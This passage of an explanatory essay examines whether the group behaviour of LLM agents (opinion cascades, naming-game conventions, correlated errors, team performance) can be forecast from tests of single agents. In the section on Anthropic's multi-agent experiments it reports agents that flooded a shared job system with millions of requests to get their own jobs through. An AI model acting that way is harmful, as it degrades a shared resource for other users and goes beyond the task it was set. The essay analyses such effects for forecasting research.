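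Baumann and Starnini got even worse results when they gave every agent the response measured in one large group, at 155 contacts. When they matched agents by the proportion of contacts who shared the post, it took over every network even from the smallest starting group of sharers, but when they matched agents by the number of such contacts, it hardly spread.

The error can also change direction. On the sparse network, averaging hid how readily agents with few contacts share the gun post, and the forecast fell short of the real cascade by up to 50 points. A tester can't fix this by multiplying the forecast by a correction based on the network's shape, because on the same network, for the same degree of dependence on the number of contacts, the error differed between posts by a factor of about two.

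### Why the forecast should succeed here

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement between forecast and simulation is expected. Each decision is a YES or a NO that depends only on the post, m, and k, and the answers are independent. If f is measured accurately, a random draw from f(m, k) is therefore statistically the same as a query to the model.

The experiment excluded most of the things that could have spoiled the forecast, so its success is weak evidence about agents in general. The failure of the averaged response is more informative, because even for agents this simple, a plausible measurement that left out one number from the prompt gave badly wrong forecasts.

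The police post, and to a lesser extent the post on limiting migration, spread slightly earlier in the language-model simulations than predicted from the measured response. Sampling error is one possible cause, because cascades near their tipping points amplify small errors in f.

### What would break it

The formula for repeated exposure assumes that each refusal leaves the next decision unaffected, so it would fail for an agent that remembers its refusals and is influenced by them. Suppose the agent with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 remembers its first refusal and sticks to it. Its chance of sharing by the time all three contacts have shared drops from 96 percent to 10 percent. A tester who asks each question separately would still measure the same three probabilities. A tester can account for a short memory by measuring the agent's response in every possible memory state. *Group size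 effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) does this for a game in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word.

Real agents also read what others write and often know who wrote it. The gap between expert and unreliable peers in Banerjee and Moghaddas's test shows how far such information can move the curve. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the response to recordings of group discussions, but this requires running groups first.

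The equation can also fail because of the network's shape, even when the measurement is accurate. Gleeson and Cahalane's theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other, which is untrue of most circles of friends. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks with the same number of links and found that beliefs of borderline plausibility reached 67 percent of agents when neighbors tended to be linked to each other, and 43 percent when they did not. Repeated contact between the same agents matters too. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which agents reached agreement on a fixed, sparse network because neighbors influenced each other repeatedly, but failed to agree when everyone could meet everyone. If the network is known, a forecaster can deal with both problems by simulating it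 with random draws from the measured response.

The number of contacts each agent has often isn't known in advance, because accounts come and go and the owner of a platform may not publish who follows whom. Baumann and Starnini built their own networks, so they could measure responses for exactly the numbers of contacts that occurred in them. Someone who doesn't know these numbers has to cover a wide range, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest one. Covering every number up to 1,000 contacts, at 200 queries per measured response, would take about 100 million queries for one post. Baumann and Starnini leave open whether a model's responses are regular enough to fill the gaps by interpolation. Their theory shows that accuracy matters most near the tipping point and, in uneven networks, for the hubs.

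The result also rests on one small model and one wording of the prompt, and other models respond differently. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a wrong answer from seven peers as some of the peers switched to the right one. Models with up to 4 billion parameters gave in 28 percent of the time when no peer gave the right answer, 25 percent when two did, and 3.5 percent when a majority of four did. Models with 27 billion or more gave in 7 percent of the time when no peer gave the right answer, and less with each peer that switched. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it covers conformed to some degree, but often no more with 10 other participants than with 5. The models that companies use as agents may therefore depend less on the number of contacts than mistral:7b does, or depend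 on it in a different way.

In groups that mix models, a tester needs at least one response function for each model. That may not be enough, because *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that how easily a model gives way to its peers depends on whether they are copies of the same model. If a model responds differently to each kind of peer, a group of three models needs nine response functions, one for each pairing of a model with a kind of peer, and more if an agent sees several kinds of peer at once.

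## Why an accurate model of each agent can still miss the group

Every measured response function contains small errors, and feedback and correlation can each turn them into a large error in the group forecast. Feedback does this over time, because a surrogate that runs without the real agents responds to situations that its own earlier mistakes helped produce. Correlation can do it within a single round, because forecasts often simulate agents as acting independently, while real agents may go wrong on the same occasions.

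### How errors feed back

A forecaster can check a surrogate one step at a time by giving it a real situation from a recorded group and comparing its prediction with what the agent did next. Each check starts from the true record, so a mistake in one round doesn't affect the next. In a rollout, the surrogate gets only the group's starting point and generates every later round itself, so a mistake in one round can affect all the rounds after it.

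Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a limit on how far the error can grow:

e(t + 1) ≤ L e(t) + ε

Here e(t) is the error after t rounds, ε is the largest error the surrogate makes in a single step, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing difference. If L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If L is 1, errors can add up with each round, and if L is above 1, they can grow geometrically.

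For the invented agent from the previous section, L is the slope of the response curve. Near the group's resting points, the slope is 0.3, and a surrogate that adds an error of one percentage point each round ends up wrong by at most 1.4 points. Near the tipping point, the slope is 1.35, and the same surrogate can be wrong by about 10 points after five rounds.

### Ten thousand recorded discussions

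El and colleagues ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each group running on one of four small models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Each group discussed either a math problem with two possible answers or a political statement. The agents in a group had different personas. For math, a persona was a worked solution to some other problem, and for politics, it was a short profile of a real person. Each agent had friendly and unfriendly contacts in a network. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its contacts' latest messages, chose a side, and wrote a short message with a reason.

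The surrogate that El and colleagues fitted to these recordings predicts an agent's next choice from its persona, the question, and the current choices of its friendly and unfriendly contacts. On their measure, always predicting "no change" scores 50 percent in the one-step test. The surrogate scored 75 to 86 percent in that test but only 61 to 77 percent in rollouts, where predicting that every agent would keep its starting opinion scored 53 to 65 percent. The surrogate therefore lost much of its advantage over predicting no change. The drop from one-step to rollout scores was similar in a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the score on political statements fell from 82 to 70 percent.

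Some of this loss comes from variation between runs, not from errors in the surrogate. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the four runs often ended differently. One might keep its original majority while another split. No surrogate could predict every run correctly, so they also compared the mix of outcomes. The surrogate did well on this measure because its errors about individual agents largely canceled out. Its predicted shares of groups that kept their majority, reversed it, split and so on were wrong by an average of about 3 percentage points for math and 5 for politics, although it had too many agents repeatedly switching positions.

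### Better predictions of agents, mixed results for groups

In the single-author preprint *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalyzed 9,455 of these recordings, leaving out those with inconsistent votes. Itkin compared small surrogates that differ in the information they receive. One gets the average opinion of the whole group, and another also gets the opinions of each agent's contacts. Itkin scored each surrogate on the agents' next choices using log loss, a penalty that grows as the surrogate gives a lower probability to the agent's actual choice. For the group score, Itkin used rollouts to forecast the split of opinion and compared it with the recorded one.

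The tests covered four models and two kinds of question, using either new questions alone or new questions and new networks together, which made 16 settings. Information about contacts improved the prediction of individual choices in all 16. It improved the group forecast in 14, but the gain was statistically distinguishable from zero in only six. For GPT-4o-mini on new math problems, log loss for individual choices fell from 0.567 to 0.215, while the group forecast's average error in the share of agents on each side fell only from 18.5 to 16.8 percentage points.

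In one setting, with Llama-3.1-8B, political statements and new networks, adding information about contacts cut log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the group error from 21 to 27 points. A surrogate that ignored the other agents had the worst log loss of the three, 0.224, but a group error of only 9 points, possibly because its mistakes about one agent could not spread to others. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because it shows a clear reversal, so it is an illustration and not a typical outcome.

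Averaged over the four models, information about contacts reduced the group error by 1.6 points on new questions. When the networks were also new, the reduction was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Giving every surrogate information about the questions and personas moved that interval just above zero. Itkin also tried five other random splits of the questions between fitting and testing. The gain for individual agents was clear in all five, but the gain for the group on new questions was indistinguishable from zero in three.

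In a later experiment, Itkin traced one error directly to feedback. Adding past opinions to a surrogate for a Gemma model made it better at predicting individual choices but worse at predicting the group, because the past opinions it had generated itself pushed the forecast toward agreement. Itkin could not confidently reproduce the harm to the group forecast on 24 new statements. In the same test, for a Qwen model, a surrogate with only two numbers did far better than one that used the network. The two numbers were the chance that an agent who currently agrees will agree in the next round, and the same chance for an agent who currently disagrees. Itkin estimated them from the group's first three rounds and adjusted the network surrogate to the same rounds, but the network surrogate's squared error was still about 11 times as large.

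The reanalysis is limited by having a single author and by resting its main comparison on 18 held-out questions. Itkin's surrogates also leave out information that El and colleagues used, so the absolute errors of these surrogates do not show how good the original surrogate is. Still, the reanalysis gives good support for its modest central claim that a better score on individual choices is not enough evidence of a better group forecast.

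### What the individual errors add up to

Itkin's explanation uses a standard identity from probability theory. Let D be the divergence between the real group and the surrogate, a number that is zero when both give the same probability to every possible history. Then

D = Σₜ E[Cₜ + Σᵢ Dᵢₜ],

where Dᵢₜ is the surrogate's error about agent i in round t, Cₜ measures how far the agents' choices in that round are from being independent, and E is the average over the histories that the real group can produce. The formula assumes a surrogate that draws each agent's choice independently.

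A one-step test of individual predictions covers only the Dᵢₜ terms. Suppose two agents each act in half of the rounds, always together. A surrogate that gives each agent an independent 50 percent chance of acting has no individual error, but it predicts that both act in 25 percent of rounds when they actually do so in 50 percent.

Itkin did not measure Cₜ. In the recordings, the agents chose separately within each round, so any correlation must come from something the surrogate's record leaves out. The wording of the messages is the obvious candidate, since several agents who read the same persuasive message may change sides together. El and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it loses the content of messages.

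The divergence D also limits the group error. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of agents that agree, the forecast of its average can be wrong by at most √(D/2). However, a surrogate with a lower limit can still have a larger error. Suppose 32 agents decide independently for eight rounds, each agreeing with a true probability of 50 percent. One surrogate uses 52 percent for half of the agents and 48 percent for the rest. Its limit is 32 percentage points, but its errors cancel and its forecast of the average share is exactly right. A second surrogate uses 51 percent for every agent. It is more accurate about each agent and its limit is only 16 points, but its forecast is wrong by one point.

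Errors cancel this way even without interaction. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes language models that predict how people of different types respond. In one case, a more complete profile of each person made the predictions about individuals less accurate but the predicted distribution more accurate. The model had been predicting one type too often and another too rarely, and the fuller profiles reduced both errors.

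### Ten agents that err together

Correlation between agents' mistakes has its largest effect on rare events that happen only when several agents fail at once. Suppose ten agents each make a mistake 10 percent of the time, and the group fails when a majority, six or more, is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the group fails about 0.015 percent of the time. If all ten always act alike, it fails 10 percent of the time, nearly 700 times as often. In both cases each agent scores 90 percent alone, and the group makes an average of one mistake per job.

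A little correlation is enough to spoil the independent forecast. If the ten agents act alike on one occasion in ten and independently otherwise, a majority errs about 1 percent of the time, which is still almost 70 times the independent figure. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent agents a correlated group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

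where ρ is the correlation between any two agents. With ρ = 0.1, ten agents are worth about five, and no number of agents is worth more than ten.

According to the same paper, repeated answers from one model are correlated because some tasks are harder than others. A tester can therefore learn something about correlation from a single agent. An agent with a 10 percent error rate may fail one time in ten on every task, or fail every time on a tenth of the tasks. When copies work on the same task, copies of the first kind of agent will fail independently and copies of the second kind will fail together. Both kinds have the same average score, but a tester can tell them apart by repeating each task.

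Different models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the panel may explain part of that shortfall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) better isolates the effect of correlation by comparing a panel's actual accuracy with a simulation in which the same judges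 keep their individual error patterns but vote independently. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Agents that act alike can help or harm a group, depending on the information they receive. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language-model traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more language-model traders kept the price closer to the true value. But when they gave every trader the same comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the price error grew with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline.

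Ross and colleagues go further than their experiments support when they conclude that individual quality and group behavior can diverge "in ways that no individual evaluation can detect". They measured the correlation between models by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios separately, with no market. A tester who showed one trader the misleading comments would have seen it trade in the wrong direction much of the time. Ordinary benchmarks would miss the problem, but a single-agent test designed for it might not.

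### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives examples of agents making the same choice without being asked to. In an early version of an experiment where groups of agents built a computer game together, agents running on the same model all started at the same time, and 18 of 30 named their branch (a working copy of the code) "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, with no guidance on subject, repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" for their first story. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

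A forecaster could have predicted the branch names from tests of one agent. If an agent starting alone picks a particular name 60 percent of the time, 30 agents that don't influence each other will pick it 18 times on average. But evaluators testing a single agent have no reason to record the name, because any name is fine when only one agent uses it.

In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Feedback may have added to the correlation, since a crowded queue gives each agent more reason to keep asking. Frequent requests can be a sensible way for one agent to get a job into a free queue. A solo test that scores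 only whether the job went through could therefore reward the behavior that crowded the queue.

These are individual examples, and Anthropic does not report how often such things happened across repeated runs. It expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. A forecaster therefore can't apply the figure of 18 in 30 to deployed agents, but has no good reason to assume that they act independently either.

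## How outcomes change with the number of agents

Adding agents to a group affects a forecast in three ways. A rare event gets more chances to happen. Luck matters less, so an outcome that is close to a coin toss among five agents can be nearly certain among a thousand. Some groups also behave differently once they pass a certain size, for example by failing to reach an agreement that smaller groups always reach.

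### More chances for a rare event

Suppose each agent does something harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N agents does it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each agent independently has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it is about 1 percent for 10 agents, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99.99 percent for 10,000. Each agent behaves the same way in the larger group, so a tester can compute these figures from the rate measured in tests of a single agent.

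Measuring p accurately enough is the hard part. An agent that fails 0.3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, yet 1,000 copies acting once each would produce at least one failure about 95 percent of the time. Deployed agents also act many times. If 1,000 agents each do 100 tasks a day, a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks will occur on about 63 percent of days, but a tester would need hundreds of thousands of trials to measure its rate.

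The formula also assumes independence. If all 1,000 copies always failed together, the chance of a failure would stay at 0.1 percent.

### The naming game

Most research on the other two effects uses the naming game, a model of how a group comes to share a convention, such as a name for an object. At each step, the experimenter draws two agents at random, and each picks a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each then learns what the other picked. Agents get no points for group-wide agreement.

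Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using letters of the alphabet as the words. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger population. With 24 agents and ten letters, every model's groups settled on a single letter. For three of the models this took about 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agreed about as fast.

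Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though any letter would have worked equally well. Individual preference was part of the reason. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly started with A, and the group settled on A. But the imbalance also appeared when agents had no measurable preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each letter almost equally often, yet their groups settled on M more often than on Q.

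The cause is how agents respond to their memories. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched, so second choices were still balanced. On the third choice, agents picked M 56 percent of the time, averaged over the eight most likely memories. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. From then on, agents met M more often in successful encounters, which reinforced the preference for M.

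Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is not easy to deduce from agents in isolation. That is true if a test records only an agent's first choice. But each probability in their explanation describes how a single agent responds to a particular memory, so their experiment is not evidence against forecasting the bias from single-agent tests that measure those responses.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing patterns from their training text, which could include descriptions of this well-known game. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that some words succeed more often than others even when agents start without a preference. A measured response predicts the group's behavior wherever the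 model learned it, so the dispute matters mainly for deciding whether the results carry over to situations that no training text describes.

### From 3 agents to 10,000

Flint and colleagues, including Ashery's co-authors, published the most systematic study of group size in August 2026, after a preprint in October 2025. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, and replaced the letters with 11 pairs of words that touch on stereotypes, such as "straight" and "gay". With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the two words in every state and used them to simulate groups of any size. The results agreed closely with those from groups in which the language model made each decision.

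In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Agents that slightly favored "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" much more often than the individual preference suggested.
- It created preferences. Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
- It reversed others. Agents that preferred "straight" formed groups that usually settled on "gay".

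A simple version of the naming game, in which every agent has a fixed bias, reproduces only the amplification of bias. The direction of the group's bias also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and nearly all runs with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Going from 10 to 100 agents can therefore change the outcome a lot for one pair of words and very little for another.

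Group size sometimes changed the kind of outcome as well as the degree. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of 6 or more, so a test with 4 agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups. Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", agreed when small but stayed divided above a certain size.

In a small group, a word that gets ahead early by chance soon fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it. In a large group, these chance leads average out, and the group follows the path that mean-field theory predicts from the measured responses. For most models and words, either only agreement on the favored word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable but the starting point leads to the favored one. For "less" and "more" in Llama groups, agreement on neither word is stable.

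In a statement on the website of City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the team argues that "testing a single group size is not enough either" and that testers have to try a range of sizes. With their method, a tester who has the 1,365 measurements can simulate another size without querying the model again. Flint and colleagues also point out that "bias" here means only a mismatch between what agents prefer and what the group settles on. Such a mismatch doesn't show that the group's choice is worse by human standards.

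### Luck and weak preferences

A formula can estimate the point at which preference, rather than chance, determines the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies a naming game without rewards, in which one agent says a word and another hears it and adjusts. A speaker says one word even when it is undecided, so each message is partly random, but listeners treat it as evidence. Tanaka calls the result memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, the random spread of gene variants that give no advantage.

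With two words, the chance that the group settles on the first one is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

N is the number of agents, m is the number of words in each message, and α is how far one message moves a listener, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The bias h measures how much speakers lean toward the first word. Chance mostly determines the outcome when N is much smaller than α/(m|h|), and the bias mostly determines it when N is much larger.

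Suppose m = 1, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, so that an otherwise undecided agent says the first word 50.25 percent of the time. The group settles on that word in about 56 percent of runs with 5 agents, 73 percent with 20, and 99 percent with 100. A tester would need to sample about 160,000 single answers to distinguish 50.25 percent from 50 percent with reasonable confidence, so a preference too small to show up in an ordinary test can determine what a large group does. Flint and colleagues avoided the need for so many samples by reading the model's probabilities directly, which not every developer allows.

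In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 agents naming the same thing settled on "Dog" in some runs and "Cat" in others, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". The number of interactions needed to settle grew roughly as the square of the group size for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tanaka estimated α by fitting it to the recorded groups, so this part of the forecast did not come from one agent alone. A tester could probably measure α on a single agent by showing it one message and recording how much its answers shift, though α may change as the agent's memory fills up.

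Tanaka concludes, probably correctly, that agreement among agents is not in itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer. In a small group, agreement may result from a chance event early on, and in a large group, from a slight preference that every copy shares.

### When agreement fails

The groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied became harder to unite as they grew. Each agent in their experiments sees a list of everyone else's opinions, and β, the strength of its tendency to follow the majority, generally falls as the list gets longer. Meanwhile, the strength a group needs to become unanimous in a reasonable time rises with its size, approximately as

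β = ½ ln N,

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The critical group size is where the falling and rising curves cross. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required strength at 1,000 agents, the largest size they measured.

Below the critical size, the time a group takes to agree grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. Above it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice the group never becomes unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues illustrated this with 150 Llama agents that made a series of arbitrary decisions and split up whenever they failed to agree. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

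Here, a group fails to agree if even one agent dissents. At GPT-4o's critical size of 80, the equation for β implies that support for one opinion hovers around 99 percent, which leaves about one dissenter. Majorities disappear only in larger groups, where β falls below 1. One dissenter may be a serious problem for a coding team whose members must all use the same file format. Someone worried about a crowd of trading agents all selling at once would care much more about the size at which majorities disappear.

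A tester can calculate both sizes from one agent by showing it lists of different lengths and estimating β for each. The critical size grew steeply with the models' scores on a standard knowledge test. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how many current agents could coordinate.

Settings that the deployer chooses matter too. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, in groups of 50 to 150 agents running on three small models. One agent proposed a word and the other answered YES or NO. After a YES, both forgot all their other words. After a NO, the listener added the word to its list. If π is the chance of a YES when the word is already on the list, and φ the chance when it isn't, their theory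 predicts that a large group with two words left will move toward agreement when

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

Higher temperatures slowed agreement for Llama 3.1 8B, made little difference for Mistral 7B, and sped it up for Phi-3. The formula did not predict the Phi-3 results. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 had π of about 0.75 and φ near zero, which easily satisfies the formula's condition for agreement, but 150 agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, π was about 0.30, which fails the condition, yet the group agreed quickly. The formula leaves out the long lists that build up before only two words remain, and chance can help a group of 150 agree in ways that it wouldn't help a very large one. De Nobili and colleagues also measured π and φ during group runs and found that the rates changed over time, so a tester working with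 one agent would have to measure them for lists of many lengths.

### Networks and committed minorities

In all these experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. Passaro and colleagues used the responses Flint's team had measured to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. The network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

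In one exception, the contact network changed which word large groups of GPT-4o agents chose. When all agents could meet each other, they settled on "she" over "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, they settled on "he" in 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. Sparse networks also slowed agreement, by a factor of up to 12 for one pair of words, but most of the delay disappeared once each agent had 16 contacts.

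A group can change its convention after settling on one. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other word and looked for the smallest share of these committed agents that would convert everyone else. Experiments with people had put this share at about 25 percent. For language models it ranged from 2 percent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which word the group already used. Groups gave up a disfavored word much more easily than a favored one, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the disfavored word with no committed agents.

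Figures from such small groups can be misleading because a few chance encounters can change the result. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the share needed may rise or fall as a group grows, but eventually settles at a value independent of size. Mean-field theory reproduces this value from measured responses. A tester can therefore calculate a single threshold for all large populations of one model, although it depends on the two conventions. For one pair, the threshold was 3 percent in one direction and over 63 percent in the other.

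The network also changes the threshold. Passaro and colleagues found that displacing Phi-4's favored word typically took 29 percent of agents when everyone could meet everyone, but 13 percent when each agent had four contacts. For Llama, the threshold rose from 24 percent to 31 percent when contacts were limited in the same way. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the typical threshold was 16 percent when committed agents were placed at random and 3 percent when they were placed at the hubs. A threshold measured in a group where everyone can meet everyone can therefore make a population look safer than it is.

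### How close the tests come to real populations

The number of agents in experiments is not far from the number in actual deployments. Ashery's team ran up to 200 agents, Tanaka 800 and De Marzo's team 1,000, with a language model making every decision, although the 1,000-agent experiment was run only once. Simulations that use measured responses instead reach 100,000 agents. Passaro and colleagues cite about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI in July 2026, and hundreds of thousands on Moltbook, a social platform for agents.

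The larger gap is in the agents' task, since each simulated population consists of copies of one model choosing between two words, with a memory of five encounters. Replacing the two words with the ten letters that Ashery's team used would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 10 billion. A forecaster would then have to measure the model's responses to a sample of memories and assume that it responds similarly to similar memories. None of these studies tests that assumption.

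Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons along with their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences grew stronger with group size. But the extra cost limited how many sizes they could test, and they have not established whether reversals occur in that setting.

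## Individual ability and team performance

In the naming game, no word was better than another, but companies usually give teams of agents tasks that can be done well or badly, such as finding a bug or answering a hard question. They often know how well each model does such tasks alone. Forecasting a team's performance would be easy if good members reliably made good teams, but psychologists disagree about how far that is true of people.

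### Groups of people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores. A group's score on this factor also predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

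Members' individual intelligence only weakly predicted how well their group performed. Across both studies, the collective intelligence factor had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the smartest member. Average intelligence therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the variance between groups. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

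In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2017, *Smart Groups of Smart People*) came close to the opposite conclusion. Individual intelligence accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups, and even turn-taking did not help. Part of the disagreement may come from their statistical model, which separates ability from errors in measuring it. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is.

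Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They again found a single factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their skills did. This is good evidence that the factor exists. How much individual skill matters is less settled, because Woolley is a co-author and the answer may depend on the tasks and on how researchers measure skill. A forecaster should test the group itself on other tasks if Woolley is right, but testing the members is nearly enough if Bates and Gupta are right.

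### A team and its best member

With language models, researchers can compare a team's score with its members' scores on the same questions. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four that mixed stronger and weaker models. Each team answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The members answered alone, then held four rounds of open discussion with no assigned roles, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

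In the table, "team told" means the prompt named the member with the most expertise on each question. The last column gives the share of questions that at least one member could answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Team | Team told | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
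| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by 6 to 41 percent. These figures compare the team with the last column, which assumes a judge who always knows which member is right. That column also counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, at least one of four models guessing independently would be right 68 percent of the time.

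Compared with the best single model, the teams lost by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by 2 points or less on the other four benchmarks, which is too little to mean much with 100 questions. A forecast that each team would match its best member would therefore have been nearly right on four of the five benchmarks. The paper's conclusion also states that the shortfall of 6 to 41 percent remains when the team knows who the expert is, but its table shows a shortfall of about 4 to 24 percent in that case, with the team beating the best single model on four benchmarks. Deployed teams don't get this help, because someone has to know which model is strongest on each question.

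The evidence that teams waste expertise is stronger on puzzles that psychologists use with people. In Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by their importance for surviving a yacht fire, and its error is the total distance between its ranking and the US Coast Guard's. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the Coast Guard's reasoning. The team's error was 56 percent larger than that agent's when the agents didn't know which of them had the reasoning, and 59 percent larger when they did. Groups of people usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agent teams used only two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

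The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because the other members proposed compromises. In a similar puzzle about a crash on the moon, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. The more often non-experts did this, the further the team fell behind its expert (a correlation of 0.55 on the moon puzzle). Teams of eight fell further behind than teams of two. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, so a single member that argued for the worst possible ranking did little damage.

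Teams also did at least as well as their average member, so the solo scores gave a rough range for the team's result. A team's position in that range depended partly on how far members moved toward each other's opinions. Solo scores don't measure this, but a tester could measure it in a single agent by showing it an expert's ranking and recording how much its own ranking changes.

### Copies that vote and copies that average

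How much a team gains from extra members depends on how it combines their work. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks on this basis in 1972. In a disjunctive task, one right member is enough if the group recognizes the right answer. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors may cancel. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* covers both kinds, with experiments on 13 open-weight models and teams of up to 30 copies.

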